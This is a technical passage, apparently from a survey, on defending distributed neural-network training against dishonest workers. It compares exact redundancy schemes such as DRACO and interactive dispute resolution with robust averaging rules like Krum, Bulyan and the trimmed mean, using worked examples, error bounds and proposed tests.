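The geometric median was slow because the server spent over 80% of each step finding it. No formula gives this point directly, so the server has to search for it. Other robust rules take much less computation. For instance, a median or trimmed mean of each coordinate requires little more than sorting. If the server had used a rule that combined the reports in a second or two, each step would have taken about 43 seconds, compared with 68 for the repetition code. The experiments therefore show that DRACO was faster than one particular rule, but they don't establish that exact defences are generally faster than statistical ones.

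The measurements also understate how much DRACO would slow a run that spends most of its time computing. Tolerating five dishonest workers takes eleven copies of every gradient, and the repetition code spent nearly 13 times as long on computing as the plain mean. Yet the whole step took only 2.3 times as long, because each worker had just four images to process in ordinary training and sending the results took far longer than computing them. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained ResNet-18 on 15 machines and raised f from one to seven. At f = 7, every worker computes the entire batch, but the time to reach 70% accuracy hardly increased. In a run dominated by computing, eleven copies would make each step close to eleven times as long, unless the operator bought many more machines.

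### Making more copies only after a disagreement

Most of DRACO's extra work is unnecessary when nobody lies. If f + 1 workers compute the same gradient, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is right when they all agree. A disagreement proves that somebody lied but doesn't show who.

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) therefore starts each step with f + 1 copies of each gradient. If the copies of a gradient differ, the server assigns that gradient to f more workers and takes a majority vote among all 2f + 1 copies. The vote gives the right value and identifies the workers that reported a different one. The server excludes those workers from the rest of the run and lowers f by their number.

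The scheme satisfies DRACO's bound, because a disputed gradient ends up with 2f + 1 copies. But each dispute exposes at least one dishonest worker, so disputes can occur in at most f steps. Over a long run with f = 5, the workers compute about six gradients for each one the server uses, compared with eleven in DRACO. An attacker who behaves well causes more extra computation than one who lies early, because the server keeps requesting six copies of each gradient until it catches a dishonest worker.

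Permanent exclusion makes sense if the same workers are dishonest throughout, as Gupta and Vaidya assume. It suits accidental faults less well, because it would also exclude a reliable machine that made one transient error.

They also describe a cheaper variant in which the server normally uses a single copy of each gradient and checks only some steps, chosen at random. If it checks each step with probability q, the expected share of computed gradients that go into updates is at least

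1 − q · 2f / (2f + 1)

With f = 5 and a check at one step in ten, this is 91%. A worker that sends a false gradient at every step has about a 0.5% chance of going undetected for 50 steps. The server can also vary q during training, checking more often when the loss is high.

Gupta and Vaidya also call this variant exact, but only in the sense that training eventually converges to a minimum of the loss. When q is 0.1, a worker that sends one false gradient has a 90% chance of getting it into the model. Gupta and Vaidya argue that this does no lasting harm because training converges from any starting point, but it may converge to a different model from the honest run's. Only the version that checks every step is exact in DRACO's sense.

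### Settling a dispute with questions

The server can also find the liar without extra copies from other workers. In *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023), the server asks the workers in dispute about smaller and smaller parts of their sums until it finds a single gradient on which they disagree. It then computes that gradient itself to see which worker lied.

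Suppose f = 1, and workers A and B have both computed the same four gradients, whose correct values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Worker B reports the correct sum, 10, and worker A reports 2. The dispute then goes as follows:

1. The server asks both workers for g₁ + g₂. Both answer 3, since A decides to tell the truth here in the hope of causing confusion. But A has already claimed a total of 2, so it is now committed to g₃ + g₄ = −1. Worker B is committed to 7.
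2. The server asks for g₃, and both workers answer 3. This commits A to g₄ = −4 and B to g₄ = 4.
3. The server computes g₄ and gets 4. Worker A has lied, so the correct sum is 10.

Telling the truth in the first two answers did not help A. The two halves of a worker's sum must add up to the total it has already claimed, so if two workers disagree about a total, they must also disagree about at least one half. The server always continues with a half that is in dispute. Each question halves the number of gradients under suspicion, so 10,000 gradients take only 14 halvings. (Refereed delegation, another method of checking outsourced work, applies a similar search to the successive steps of a computation.)

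Real gradients are long vectors, so during a dispute the server picks one entry in which the workers' original reports differ and asks only about that entry. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (2024; journal version 2025) extends the scheme and reduces communication further by having one worker state a value and its opponent accept or reject it with a single bit.

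For larger f, the server divides the workers into groups of f + 1 and gives everyone in a group the same gradients. Whenever two members of a group report different sums, the server puts them through this procedure, which the 2024 paper calls a match. Each match exposes at least one dishonest worker and never an honest one, so the server needs at most f matches in all. The workers that remain in a group then all report the same sum, which is correct because at least one of them is honest.

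DRACO's bound does not apply here because its proof assumes that the server only decodes the reports it receives. In the proof's two cases, the red and blue teams give the server the same reports, but the true gradient is a in one case and b in the other. A server that computes the gradient itself can distinguish the two cases.

At least f + 1 workers must still compute each gradient. If only f workers compute it, all of them may be dishonest and agree on the same false value. The server could not detect this by comparing their results, so it would have to compute every such gradient itself.

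### Eleven copies or six

Suppose f = 5 and a single group of workers has 10,000 gradients to compute for a model with a million parameters, with each gradient entry taking up 16 bits. DRACO needs eleven workers, which compute 110,000 gradients in total at every step. The scheme with questions needs six workers, which compute 60,000, and the server computes at most five more. The initial reports shrink from 22 megabytes to 12, a reduction of about 45%. For f = 10, the number of copies falls from 21 to 11, and *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* gives the reduction as 48%.

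The answers to the server's questions add very little data. With five dishonest workers who resist as long as possible, the answers total about 1,200 bits, and the questions are similar in size.

The main drawback is delay. Each of the 14 halvings in a match takes two rounds of messages, one for a worker to state a value and one for its opponent to respond, and a final vote may add one more round to the match. Five matches in succession can therefore take 145 rounds. If a round took 50 milliseconds, as it might over the internet, the server would wait more than seven seconds to update the model. The delay would be much shorter within a data centre, and it need not recur at every step if the server permanently excludes the workers it catches.

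The calculation omits some of the workers' computation. Training software usually sums the gradients in a batch as it goes, without storing each one. A worker that had kept only the total would have to recompute half of its gradients to answer the first question, a quarter for the next, and so on. Each match would require up to one more pass over its data. The new partial sums would also have to agree exactly with the original total, which rounding makes difficult.

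An operator can choose a middle course by assigning each gradient to f + u workers. Every group then contains at least u honest workers, who all return the same answer, so the server can reject any answer with fewer than u supporters without computing the gradient itself. A false answer passes this check only if at least u attackers return it. When the server computes a disputed gradient, it therefore identifies at least u attackers, so it computes at most f/u gradients, rounded down.

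A bloc's representative might lie during a match while the bloc's other members do not. The server therefore asks every member of both blocs to vote on the final disputed value and judges each worker by its own vote.

The rows below give the worst cases for f = 5 and 10,000 gradients in a group. They may come from different attacks, because attackers who force the server to compute more leave fewer matches to play.

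| Copies of each gradient | Gradients the server computes | Matches | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 145 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 116 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 87 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 58 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With eleven copies, a majority vote resolves every disagreement, and the scheme is the same as DRACO's repetition code. Additional copies can also spare the server from waiting for slow workers. With seven copies, the server can proceed without one honest worker's report in a group, although it may then have to compute five gradients, as it would with six copies.

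Hofmeister and colleagues proved that no scheme with this grouping can manage with less computation by the server. The following example, with three workers of whom two are dishonest, shows why. They agree on every gradient except the first two:

| Worker | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 3 |

Any one of the three could be the honest worker. If the server computes only g₁ and gets 2, it knows that A lied, but B and C still disagree about g₂ and it cannot tell which of them is honest. If it computes only g₂ and gets 3, it knows that B lied but cannot tell whether A or C is honest. Asking the workers more questions would not help, because dishonest workers can keep their answers consistent with their lies, so the server has to compute both gradients. In general, with f dishonest workers and f + 1 copies, the attackers can create f such disputes, each over a different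 gradient, and the server cannot be certain of the sum unless it resolves all of them.

The server must also have the training data and be able to compute gradients, so the scheme cannot be used in federations whose members keep their data private. In a data centre, the server's extra work is negligible because it computes five gradients while each worker computes 10,000.

### Questions without identical groups

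Pairwise matching relies on groups whose members all have the same gradients. In a cyclic assignment, neighbouring workers share only some of their gradients, so the server has no two sums that should be equal. Jain and colleagues solve this by comparing sets of workers instead of individuals. Their method needs only f + 1 copies of each gradient for any assignment that repeats every gradient equally often.

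Their example has three workers, one of them dishonest, and two copies of each gradient. The workers should send:

- Worker 1: g₁/2 + g₂
- Worker 2: g₂ − g₃
- Worker 3: g₁/2 + g₃

The server can get g₁ + g₂ + g₃ by adding the reports of workers 1 and 3, or by adding worker 2's report to twice worker 3's. If worker 3 adds an error e to its report, the first calculation is wrong by e and the second by 2e. The two results are equal only if e is zero, so the server detects any error worker 3 adds, however small.

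The server then searches for a disputed gradient by halving, as before. Suppose worker 3 keeps up its lie when the server asks for the parts of the reports that involve g₁ and g₂, but answers honestly about g₂ alone. The two calculations disagree about g₁. Worker 2 never computed g₁, so the second calculation's value for g₁ must come from worker 3. The server computes g₁, finds that this value is wrong and identifies worker 3 as dishonest.

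With f dishonest workers, the server compares f + 1 overlapping sets. Jain and colleagues proved that with fewer comparisons, the server could miss a lie. The flexibility requires many workers, instead of two, to answer each question. The server may also have to compute up to f + 1 − u gradients itself when there are f + u copies. With f = 5 and eight copies, it may have to compute three gradients, but with identical groups it would need to compute only one.

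Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, found that a cyclic assignment can reduce the server's work. They consider a harder task, in which the server must recover every gradient and not just the sum. Attackers can force the server to compute many gradients only if several dishonest workers all have the same several gradients, and a cyclic assignment limits how often this happens. If there are as many gradients as workers, f = 5 and each gradient has six copies, the server has to compute at most three, compared with five for identical groups. They also proved that three is the minimum for this assignment.

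Their server first computes the result with the most disagreement, since this exposes the most dishonest workers. It settles some of the other disputes without computing the result. If one set of workers could be right only if more than f others had sent false results, that set must be dishonest. In the basic version, however, workers send each of their results separately. If six workers compute each gradient and there are as many gradients as workers, each worker sends six vectors instead of one sum. For a large model, this extra communication could easily outweigh the computation the server saves. A modified version reduces the communication without adding to the server's computation.

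Another extension, *Hierarchical Gradient Coding* (2025), changes the network instead of the assignment by placing relays between the workers and the server. Each relay combines the reports from its own cluster of workers and sends the result to the server, which can still recover the exact gradient even when a cluster includes both slow and dishonest workers.

Some researchers keep the repeated work but give up exact recovery. Chen and colleagues suggested this themselves, arguing that slightly inexact updates often do little harm, and partial repetition schemes such as DETOX do this. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use cyclic gradient coding to tackle the error that robust averaging leaves when the workers' data differ.

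## Robust averaging and the error it leaves

Robust averaging needs no repeated work, but its output rarely equals the mean of the honest workers' results. The size of the error depends on the averaging rule, the number of dishonest workers and how much the honest workers' results differ.

### How the main rules work

Suppose four honest workers report the gradients (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1) and (1.1, 1.9), whose mean is (1.025, 1.95). A fifth, dishonest worker reports (−9.1, −17.8). The server knows that f is one, but not which worker is lying.

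The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. In order, the first entries are −9.1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the second entries are −17.8, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so the result is (1.0, 1.9). The trimmed mean also works on each parameter separately, dropping the f largest and f smallest values and averaging the rest. Here it averages 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 for the first parameter and 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 for the second, which gives (0.97, 1.90). This discards two honest values, 1.2 and 2.1, along with the false ones.

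The geometric median, the main alternative to DRACO in the 2018 experiments, treats each report as a point in space. Every point pulls on the result with the same strength, however far away it is, so a report of (−9,100, −17,800) would do hardly any more damage than one of (−9.1, −17.8). *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* proved that this kind of averaging can tolerate almost half the workers being dishonest.

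Krum, the selection rule of Blanchard and colleagues, returns one of the reports unchanged. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours and selects the report with the lowest score. The four honest reports score 0.15, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.17, while the false one scores more than 1,400, so Krum returns (1.0, 2.0). Multi-Krum averages the m reports with the lowest scores. With m = n − f = 4, it averages the four honest reports and gets exactly (1.025, 1.95).

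*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduces Bulyan, which combines selection with trimming. Bulyan applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to pick n − 2f reports, then averages the n − 4f values nearest the median for each parameter. It needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f dishonest ones, or seven workers to tolerate one.

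Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging examines every group of n − f reports. For each group, it computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the reports in the direction where they vary most. It then averages the reports in the group for which this eigenvalue is smallest.

The table gives each rule's output for two different false reports, along with its distance from the honest mean.

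| Rule | Output for (−9.1, −17.8) | Distance | Output for (0.8, 2.2) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (−1.00, −2.00) | 4.44 | (0.98, 2.00) | 0.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1.00, 1.90) | 0.06 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | (0.97, 1.90) | 0.08 | (0.97, 2.00) | 0.08 |
| Geometric median | (1.07, 1.90) | 0.07 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.06 |
| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.06 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.06 |
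| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | (1.025, 1.95) | 0 | (0.925, 2.05) | 0.14 |
| Smallest maximum eigenvalue | (1.025, 1.95) | 0 | (0.925, 2.05) | 0.14 |

All the robust rules handle the crude attack. The malicious report (0.8, 2.2) is harder to handle because it lies close to an honest one. Multi-Krum gives it a better score than the honest report (1.2, 1.8) and discards the honest report, so its result is twice as far from the honest mean as the plain mean is.

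### Why κ has a lower limit

The robustness coefficient κ, which limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest reports, cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose 20 workers train a model with one parameter and up to five are dishonest. Fifteen workers report 0 and five report 1. If the fifteen are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.

But the five workers who reported 1 may be honest, and five of those who reported 0 may be lying. The honest reports are then ten 0s and five 1s, with a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. The rule receives the same 20 numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/9, which is half the variance. No rule can therefore have a κ below 0.5 here. The same argument for other values of n and f gives

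κ ≥ f / (n − 2f)

With 20 workers, the lower limit on κ is 0.125 for two dishonest workers, 0.5 for five and 4.5 for nine. With ten dishonest workers, half of the total, no finite κ is possible.

Most rules fall well short of this limit. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's true coefficient as the smallest κ that covers every possible set of reports, and they prove upper and lower bounds on it for Krum and Multi-Krum. For 20 workers, their formulas give these ranges:

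| Dishonest workers | Limit for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = n − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 1.0 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 8.7 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 to 32 | 4.5 to 32 |

Krum does poorly even with few dishonest workers because it returns a single report. If half the reports are 0 and half are 1, Krum returns 0 or 1 although the mean is 0.5, so its squared error equals the variance of the reports.

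Multi-Krum has a different weakness, which is that it can discard honest outliers and keep false ones. Suppose five of the 20 workers report −1, ten report 0 and five report 0.99. Multi-Krum discards the reports of −1 because they are slightly further from the rest, and returns about 1/3. If only the five workers reporting 0.99 were dishonest, the honest mean is −1/3. Discarding the honest outliers instead of the false ones doubles the error and makes κ four times the general limit.

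Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but nobody had proved that it was robust before this 2026 analysis. With 100 workers, one of them dishonest, the bounds only place Multi-Krum's coefficient between 0.04 and 1.33. The true coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians are also unknown.

Some newer rules come closer to the limit. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) describes a rule based on the n − f reports that cluster most tightly around their mean. Finding this cluster exactly is NP-hard, but an approximation takes far less computation and still brings κ within a constant factor of the limit.

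Gaucher and colleagues adapt an estimator that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The server starts with a guess at the mean and ranks the reports by their distance from it. It shortens the longest differences between the reports and the guess to the length of the one ranked 2f, moves the guess by the sum of all the differences divided by n − f, and repeats. With more rounds, κ approaches 2f/(n − 3f), which is 0.29 when two of 20 workers are dishonest and 2 when five are. The rule has no guarantee once a third of the workers are dishonest.

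Another approach improves the reports before the server applies a rule. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues use nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it. If the rule's original coefficient is κ, Gaucher and colleagues give the new one as at most (1 + κ) · 8f/(n − f). For the geometric median with 200 workers, two of them dishonest, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient from 4.1 to 0.41. With 20 workers and still two dishonest, the guaranteed coefficient rises slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4.

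### What κ means for the finished model

A smaller κ leads directly to a lower final loss. Gaucher and colleagues consider a total loss that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ. They show that with a suitable learning rate, plain gradient descent approaches a loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

κG² / (μ(1 − κB²))

G and B again measure how much the honest workers disagree, and B covers the part that grows with the true gradient. If B is zero, the excess loss is κG²/μ. With 20 workers, a rule that reached the lower limit on κ would therefore guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.125 G²/μ if two workers were dishonest, and at most 4.5 G²/μ, 36 times as much, if nine were.

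More elaborate algorithms cannot improve on this by much. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that for any distributed algorithm, some set of losses leaves an excess of at least a constant times

(G²/μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

Gaucher and colleagues quote a version in which the constant is 1/8. Substituting κ = f/(n − 2f) into their formula gives the same expression without the 1/8, so gradient descent with an ideal rule would come within a factor of eight of the best possible guarantee. They find this somewhat surprising because the server does not need to track which worker sent which report. A server that remembered every worker's past behaviour could improve the worst case by at most a constant factor.

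Their result assumes that every honest worker computes its gradient on all its data at each step. Most training uses random batches instead, and then the workers' histories do matter.

### Noise from random batches

Two honest workers with identical data will report different gradients if they draw different batches. In ordinary training, this noise partly averages out across workers and steps. Dishonest workers can disguise their gradients as noise while pushing the result in the same direction at every step, so the error they cause does not average out.

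If the noise in each report has variance σ², a server that ignores workers' identities is left with an excess loss of order (σ²/μ) · f/(n − 2f), however long training lasts. Yang, Shi and Li (2024) report in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that noisy gradients significantly reduce accuracy even when all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

The simplest remedy is a larger batch. Using ten times as many examples per report reduces the variance to a tenth, but each step takes ten times as much computation. Gaucher and colleagues suggest increasing the batch size only as training converges.

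Momentum reduces the noise without larger batches. Each worker reports a running average of its gradients, for instance 90% of its previous report plus 10% of its new gradient. If the noise is independent from step to step, this cuts the variance to 1/19 of a single gradient's, and raising the 90% to 99% cuts it to 1/199. Honest reports then lie close together, so a false report must also lie close to them to pass as honest. But the running average includes gradients computed at earlier parameters, so it lags behind the current gradient.

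Variance reduction can remove the noise almost entirely. From time to time, each worker computes the exact gradient on all its data at some reference parameters v. At later steps it draws a random batch and reports

g_batch(w) − g_batch(v) + g_all(v)

where w stands for the current parameters, g_batch for the gradient on the batch and g_all for the gradient on all the worker's data. The batch noise in the first two terms nearly cancels when w is close to v. Each step takes two gradient computations instead of one, plus the occasional pass over all the data. Such passes are affordable for a small data set, but not for a large language model that sees most of its training text only once.

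Even with exact gradients, workers whose data come from the same distribution hold different samples from it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which analyses the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, shows that the resulting error is unavoidable. If each of n workers has N examples, the distance from the ideal parameters is at least of order

f / (n√N) + 1 / √(nN)

if we ignore the effect of the number of parameters. Honest training has the 1/√(nN) term too, because it also learns from a finite sample. The other term is the price of the attack, and the two are equal when f = √n. With 100 workers, the attack therefore becomes the larger source of error when more than ten are dishonest. More data per worker reduces both terms.

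### Differences between workers' data

Larger batches, momentum and variance reduction all bring a worker's report closer to the true gradient on that worker's own data. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, their true gradients differ, and removing the noise does not reduce that difference. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe variance reduction as not very helpful when the workers' data differ.

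Such differences also lower the number of dishonest workers that any method can tolerate. Suppose three workers train a model with one parameter w, and their losses are:

- Worker 1: w²/2
- Worker 2: a constant, because its data do not depend on w
- Worker 3: (w − 100)²/2

One worker may be dishonest. The honest loss has its minimum at 0 if that is worker 3, and at 100 if it is worker 1. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right. Replacing 100 with any larger number would increase the possible error in proportion, so no method can guarantee a limit on it.

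In both cases G is zero and B is one. If worker 3 is dishonest, for example, the honest gradients are w and 0, with a mean of w/2 and a variance of w²/4, which is the square of the mean. Both honest gradients are zero at the minimum, but elsewhere they differ too much for the server to identify a false one.

Allouah and colleagues proved that in general, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

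f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

This limit, the breakdown point, is one half if B is zero, one third if B is one, and one tenth if B² is eight. The error grows quickly as f/n approaches the limit. With five dishonest workers out of 20, the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the lower bound is 0.5 when B is zero and 1 when B is one, and there is no guarantee once B² reaches two.

Earlier theory assumed that B was zero, meaning that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeded some fixed G². This assumption fails even when fitting a straight line by least squares. The losses of workers 1 and 2 come from such a fit, with one data point each, and the variance of their gradients, w²/4, has no upper limit. Allouah and colleagues derive B² = 2L/μ − 1 for many convex problems, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the breakdown point is one in 21. This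 figure is pessimistic, since B may be much smaller for the actual data.

Gaucher and colleagues measured the leftover error with 40 honest workers training a simple classifier on the MNIST digits. The researchers varied how unevenly the ten digits were distributed across workers and added 1 to 20 dishonest workers, whose false reports stayed within a tuned multiple of the spread among honest reports. The server used the Huber rule. The table shows the excess loss remaining when gradient descent stopped improving, as a share of the starting excess loss. "Failed" means the model ended up worse than it began.

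| Dishonest workers | Same distribution | Mild differences | Strong differences | Extreme differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 41 | 0.35% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 47% |
| 5 of 45 | 7.7% | 24% | 87% | Failed |
| 10 of 50 | 29% | 88% | Failed | Failed |
| 20 of 60 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A single dishonest worker among 41 did over a hundred times as much damage when the data were extremely uneven as when all the data came from the same distribution. The failures in the bottom row fit the theory, because the Huber rule's guarantee holds only when fewer than a third of the workers are dishonest.

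Faster optimisation did not lower these figures. Gaucher and colleagues also tested a method in which the server communicates with the workers less often by using a small data set or a trusted worker's loss to approximate the total loss. With no dishonest workers and evenly spread data, it reached an excess of 0.01% in 32 rounds, compared with 2,428 for gradient descent. With one dishonest worker, its excess stopped falling at 0.36%, almost the same as for gradient descent. The accelerated methods they tested sometimes failed with fewer dishonest workers than gradient descent could tolerate.

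An operator who owns all the data can shuffle the examples before distributing them, which makes the workers' shares more alike. A federation whose members keep their records private cannot do this.

### Models with many parameters

The error grows with the number of parameters, d, because small disagreements accumulate. If the honest reports for a model with a million parameters have a standard deviation of σ in each entry, two of them are about 1,400σ apart, since their squared differences add up over a million entries.

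An attacker can take the honest mean and change a single entry by 1,000σ. This false report is about 1,400σ from each honest report, roughly as far as honest reports are from each other, so comparing distances alone gives no basis for rejecting it. In a model with one parameter, a shift of 1,000σ would be obvious. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the attacker's leeway grows at least in proportion to √d, and demonstrated a simple attack of this kind on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

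Bulyan's trimming step prevents this attack because it discards a value 1,000σ from the median of its entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it reduces the leeway to order 1/√d. In the example, an attacker can then move a single entry by about σ, a thousandth of the typical distance between an honest report and the mean. But the attacker can still move all million entries by something like σ each, which brings the total error back to about 1,000σ.

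Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging addresses the accumulated error. To move the average far in some direction, the dishonest workers have to displace their reports in that direction, which increases the variance there. The increase may be negligible relative to the total variance of a million entries, but it is noticeable relative to the variance in a single direction. The rule's error therefore depends on the largest variance in any one direction, not on the total. If the noise is equal in all directions and there are many more workers than parameters, the largest variance is smaller than the total by a factor of d, the number of parameters.

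The gain is limited because real training has far more parameters than workers. With 90 honest reports, each report alone contributes about 1/90 of the total variance in its own direction. The largest variance in any direction is therefore about 1/90 of the total rather than a millionth, and the guaranteed distance from the honest mean shrinks by a factor of nine or ten.

The rule also requires checking every group of n − f reports, which is feasible for 20 workers but not for hundreds. Gaucher and colleagues tested a filter that gives a similar guarantee with much less computation. It left a smaller error than the other rules they compared, although training was highly unstable.

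### Finding and removing the dishonest workers

If the server knew which workers were dishonest, it could ignore them and take a plain average of the others. The remaining error would then shrink to zero with further training. The method of Zhang and colleagues aims at this for networks without a server by having machines test their neighbours and cut off suspicious ones.

Each machine supplies two gradients for the test, one from each half of its set-aside data. An unusual sample normally affects only one of them, whereas data from a different distribution affect both. The neighbours combine the two gradients into a score and cut off any machine whose score exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold to limit the expected share of honest machines among those they cut off.

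After the test, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(hK), where h is the number of honest machines and K the number of further steps. The proof requires the honest machines to form a connected network among themselves and to have nearly identical parameters by the end of the robust training.

The assumption that honest workers draw their data from one distribution restricts the method more than these conditions do. A hospital with unusual patients would fail the test just as an attacker would, and removing it would deprive the model of those patients' data. Identification therefore works best where honest workers' gradients differ only through noise, but momentum or variance reduction can handle that noise without excluding any workers. Where the data differ, the server may be unable to tell which workers are dishonest even with exact gradients, as the three-worker example shows.

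### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Most training runs probably have no attackers, but robust averaging introduces an error in these runs too. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that the worst-case error without an attack increases with the number of dishonest workers the rule can tolerate.

The 20 reports from the discussion of κ illustrate the reason. Fifteen workers report 0 and five report 1, and a rule that tolerates five dishonest workers must return 0. If all 20 are honest, the right answer is 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance of all 20 reports. In general, the worst-case squared error is at least f/(n − f) times that variance. With 20 workers, this factor is 0.11 for a rule that tolerates two dishonest workers and 0.82 for one that tolerates nine.

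The trimmed mean achieves this minimum exactly. The geometric median's factor is 1 whatever f is, so it can do much worse than a lightly trimmed mean when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, gradient descent with a robust rule never brings the squared gradient below a level proportional to G² · f/(n − f), even if every worker is honest.

Robust averaging can reduce accuracy even when there are no attackers. In one experiment, ResNet-20, a small image network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with only honest workers and the ten kinds of image spread very unevenly across them. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of about 89%. Multi-Krum, set to tolerate seven dishonest workers, reached about 40%, and the trimmed mean with the same setting reached 10%, no better than guessing. Nearest neighbour mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy to as much as 86%, but only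 when the mixing step was set to tolerate just one dishonest worker.

An operator has to choose f before training, usually without knowing how many workers are dishonest. A high value protects against more attackers but discards more information from honest workers at every step. Losing that information reduces accuracy only slightly if the workers' data are similar, so the operator can be cautious and choose a high f. But if the data differ widely, a high f may do more harm than the attack it is meant to prevent.

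## Small perturbations as a test of each kind of defence

The obvious way to test a defence is to attack it and see whether training still works, but the size of the false reports heavily affects what the result proves. An exact defence has to remove every error, however small, so one small error that reaches the model proves that the defence is not exact. A defence that survives a large error may still not be exact, because many statistical defences discard large errors too.

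In the earlier example with five workers, the median was 1.0 whether the fifth worker reported its correct value or 100. A tester who compared the two results would find no difference and might conclude that the median is an exact defence. Testing a report of 0.7, which moved the median to 0.9, would have shown that it is not.

A faulty version of an exact defence can pass the same easy test. Suppose three workers in a group should each report 3.9 under the repetition code, and a programmer, to allow for rounding, replaces the majority vote with an average of all the reports within 1% of the group's median.

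| Dishonest worker's report | Majority vote | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| −390 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 3.93 | 3.9 | 3.91 |

Only the smallest of the three lies exposes the fault.

A statistical defence may allow a small error without breaking its guarantee. When the report of 0.7 moves the median to 0.9, the result is only 0.05 from the honest mean of 0.95. To refute a statistical defence, a tester has to find reports that push its output beyond the stated bound, and these need not be the smallest or the largest.

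### DRACO's tests

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO only with very large errors, either gradients multiplied by −100 or vectors with −100 in every entry. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, a vector of the second kind has a length of roughly 330,000. They judged success by test accuracy and the time taken to reach it, not by whether the trained parameters matched those of an honest run.

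A much simpler defence would probably have passed. Suppose the server gave each share of the batch to one worker and ignored any report more than ten times as long as the median report. With five dishonest workers out of 45, it would lose five shares of four images each, leaving 160 of the batch's 180 images. The experimenters picked the dishonest workers at random at every step, so no part of the data would go missing for long. The model would differ from the one in the honest run after the first step, but its accuracy would hardly suffer.

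Chen and colleagues say that DRACO converged in every experiment, as expected from their theory that it returns an identical model. The length filter would explain the results equally well.

None of this weakens the proof that DRACO is exact, which covers errors of every size. Experiments are useful for checking the program, and small errors matter most for this. For example, the cyclic code's decoder calculates each worker's error and discards any report whose error is not zero. On real hardware, rounding makes the calculated error slightly different from zero even for honest workers, so the program needs a cut-off. An error a hundred times the size of the gradient is far above the cut-off, so it does not test whether the cut-off is well chosen.

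### A more revealing test

A better test would compare parameters and use errors of decreasing size:

1. Run honest training twice with the same data, order and random seed, and check that the parameters match. If they do not, the test cannot detect an attack whose effect is smaller than the mismatch.
2. Repeat the run with f dishonest workers whose errors are 100 times the length of the gradient, then equal to it, then a hundredth of it, and so on down to a change in the last digit of a single entry.
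3. Compare the parameters with those of the honest run after every step. The first difference shows where an error got through.

The dishonest workers should also collude. A majority vote among eleven workers is hardest to get right when five send the same false value and only six send the correct one.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for the parameters because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first for each test example. Measuring accuracy therefore misses any change that does not alter those answers, including a backdoor whose trigger does not occur in the test data.

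### How a small error accumulates

Small errors that push in the same direction at every step are among the most damaging attacks on robust averaging, so they matter even to someone who is not checking a claim to exactness.

Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is 0.05w², so the gradient is 0.1w and the minimum is at zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step changes w to

w − 0.01 · (0.1w + e)

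where e is the error in the server's gradient. If e is always 0.1, w comes to rest where 0.1w + 0.1 = 0, which is at −1.0. The first step from the minimum moves w by only 0.001, but after 1,000 steps it has reached −0.63, and after 5,000 steps −0.99.

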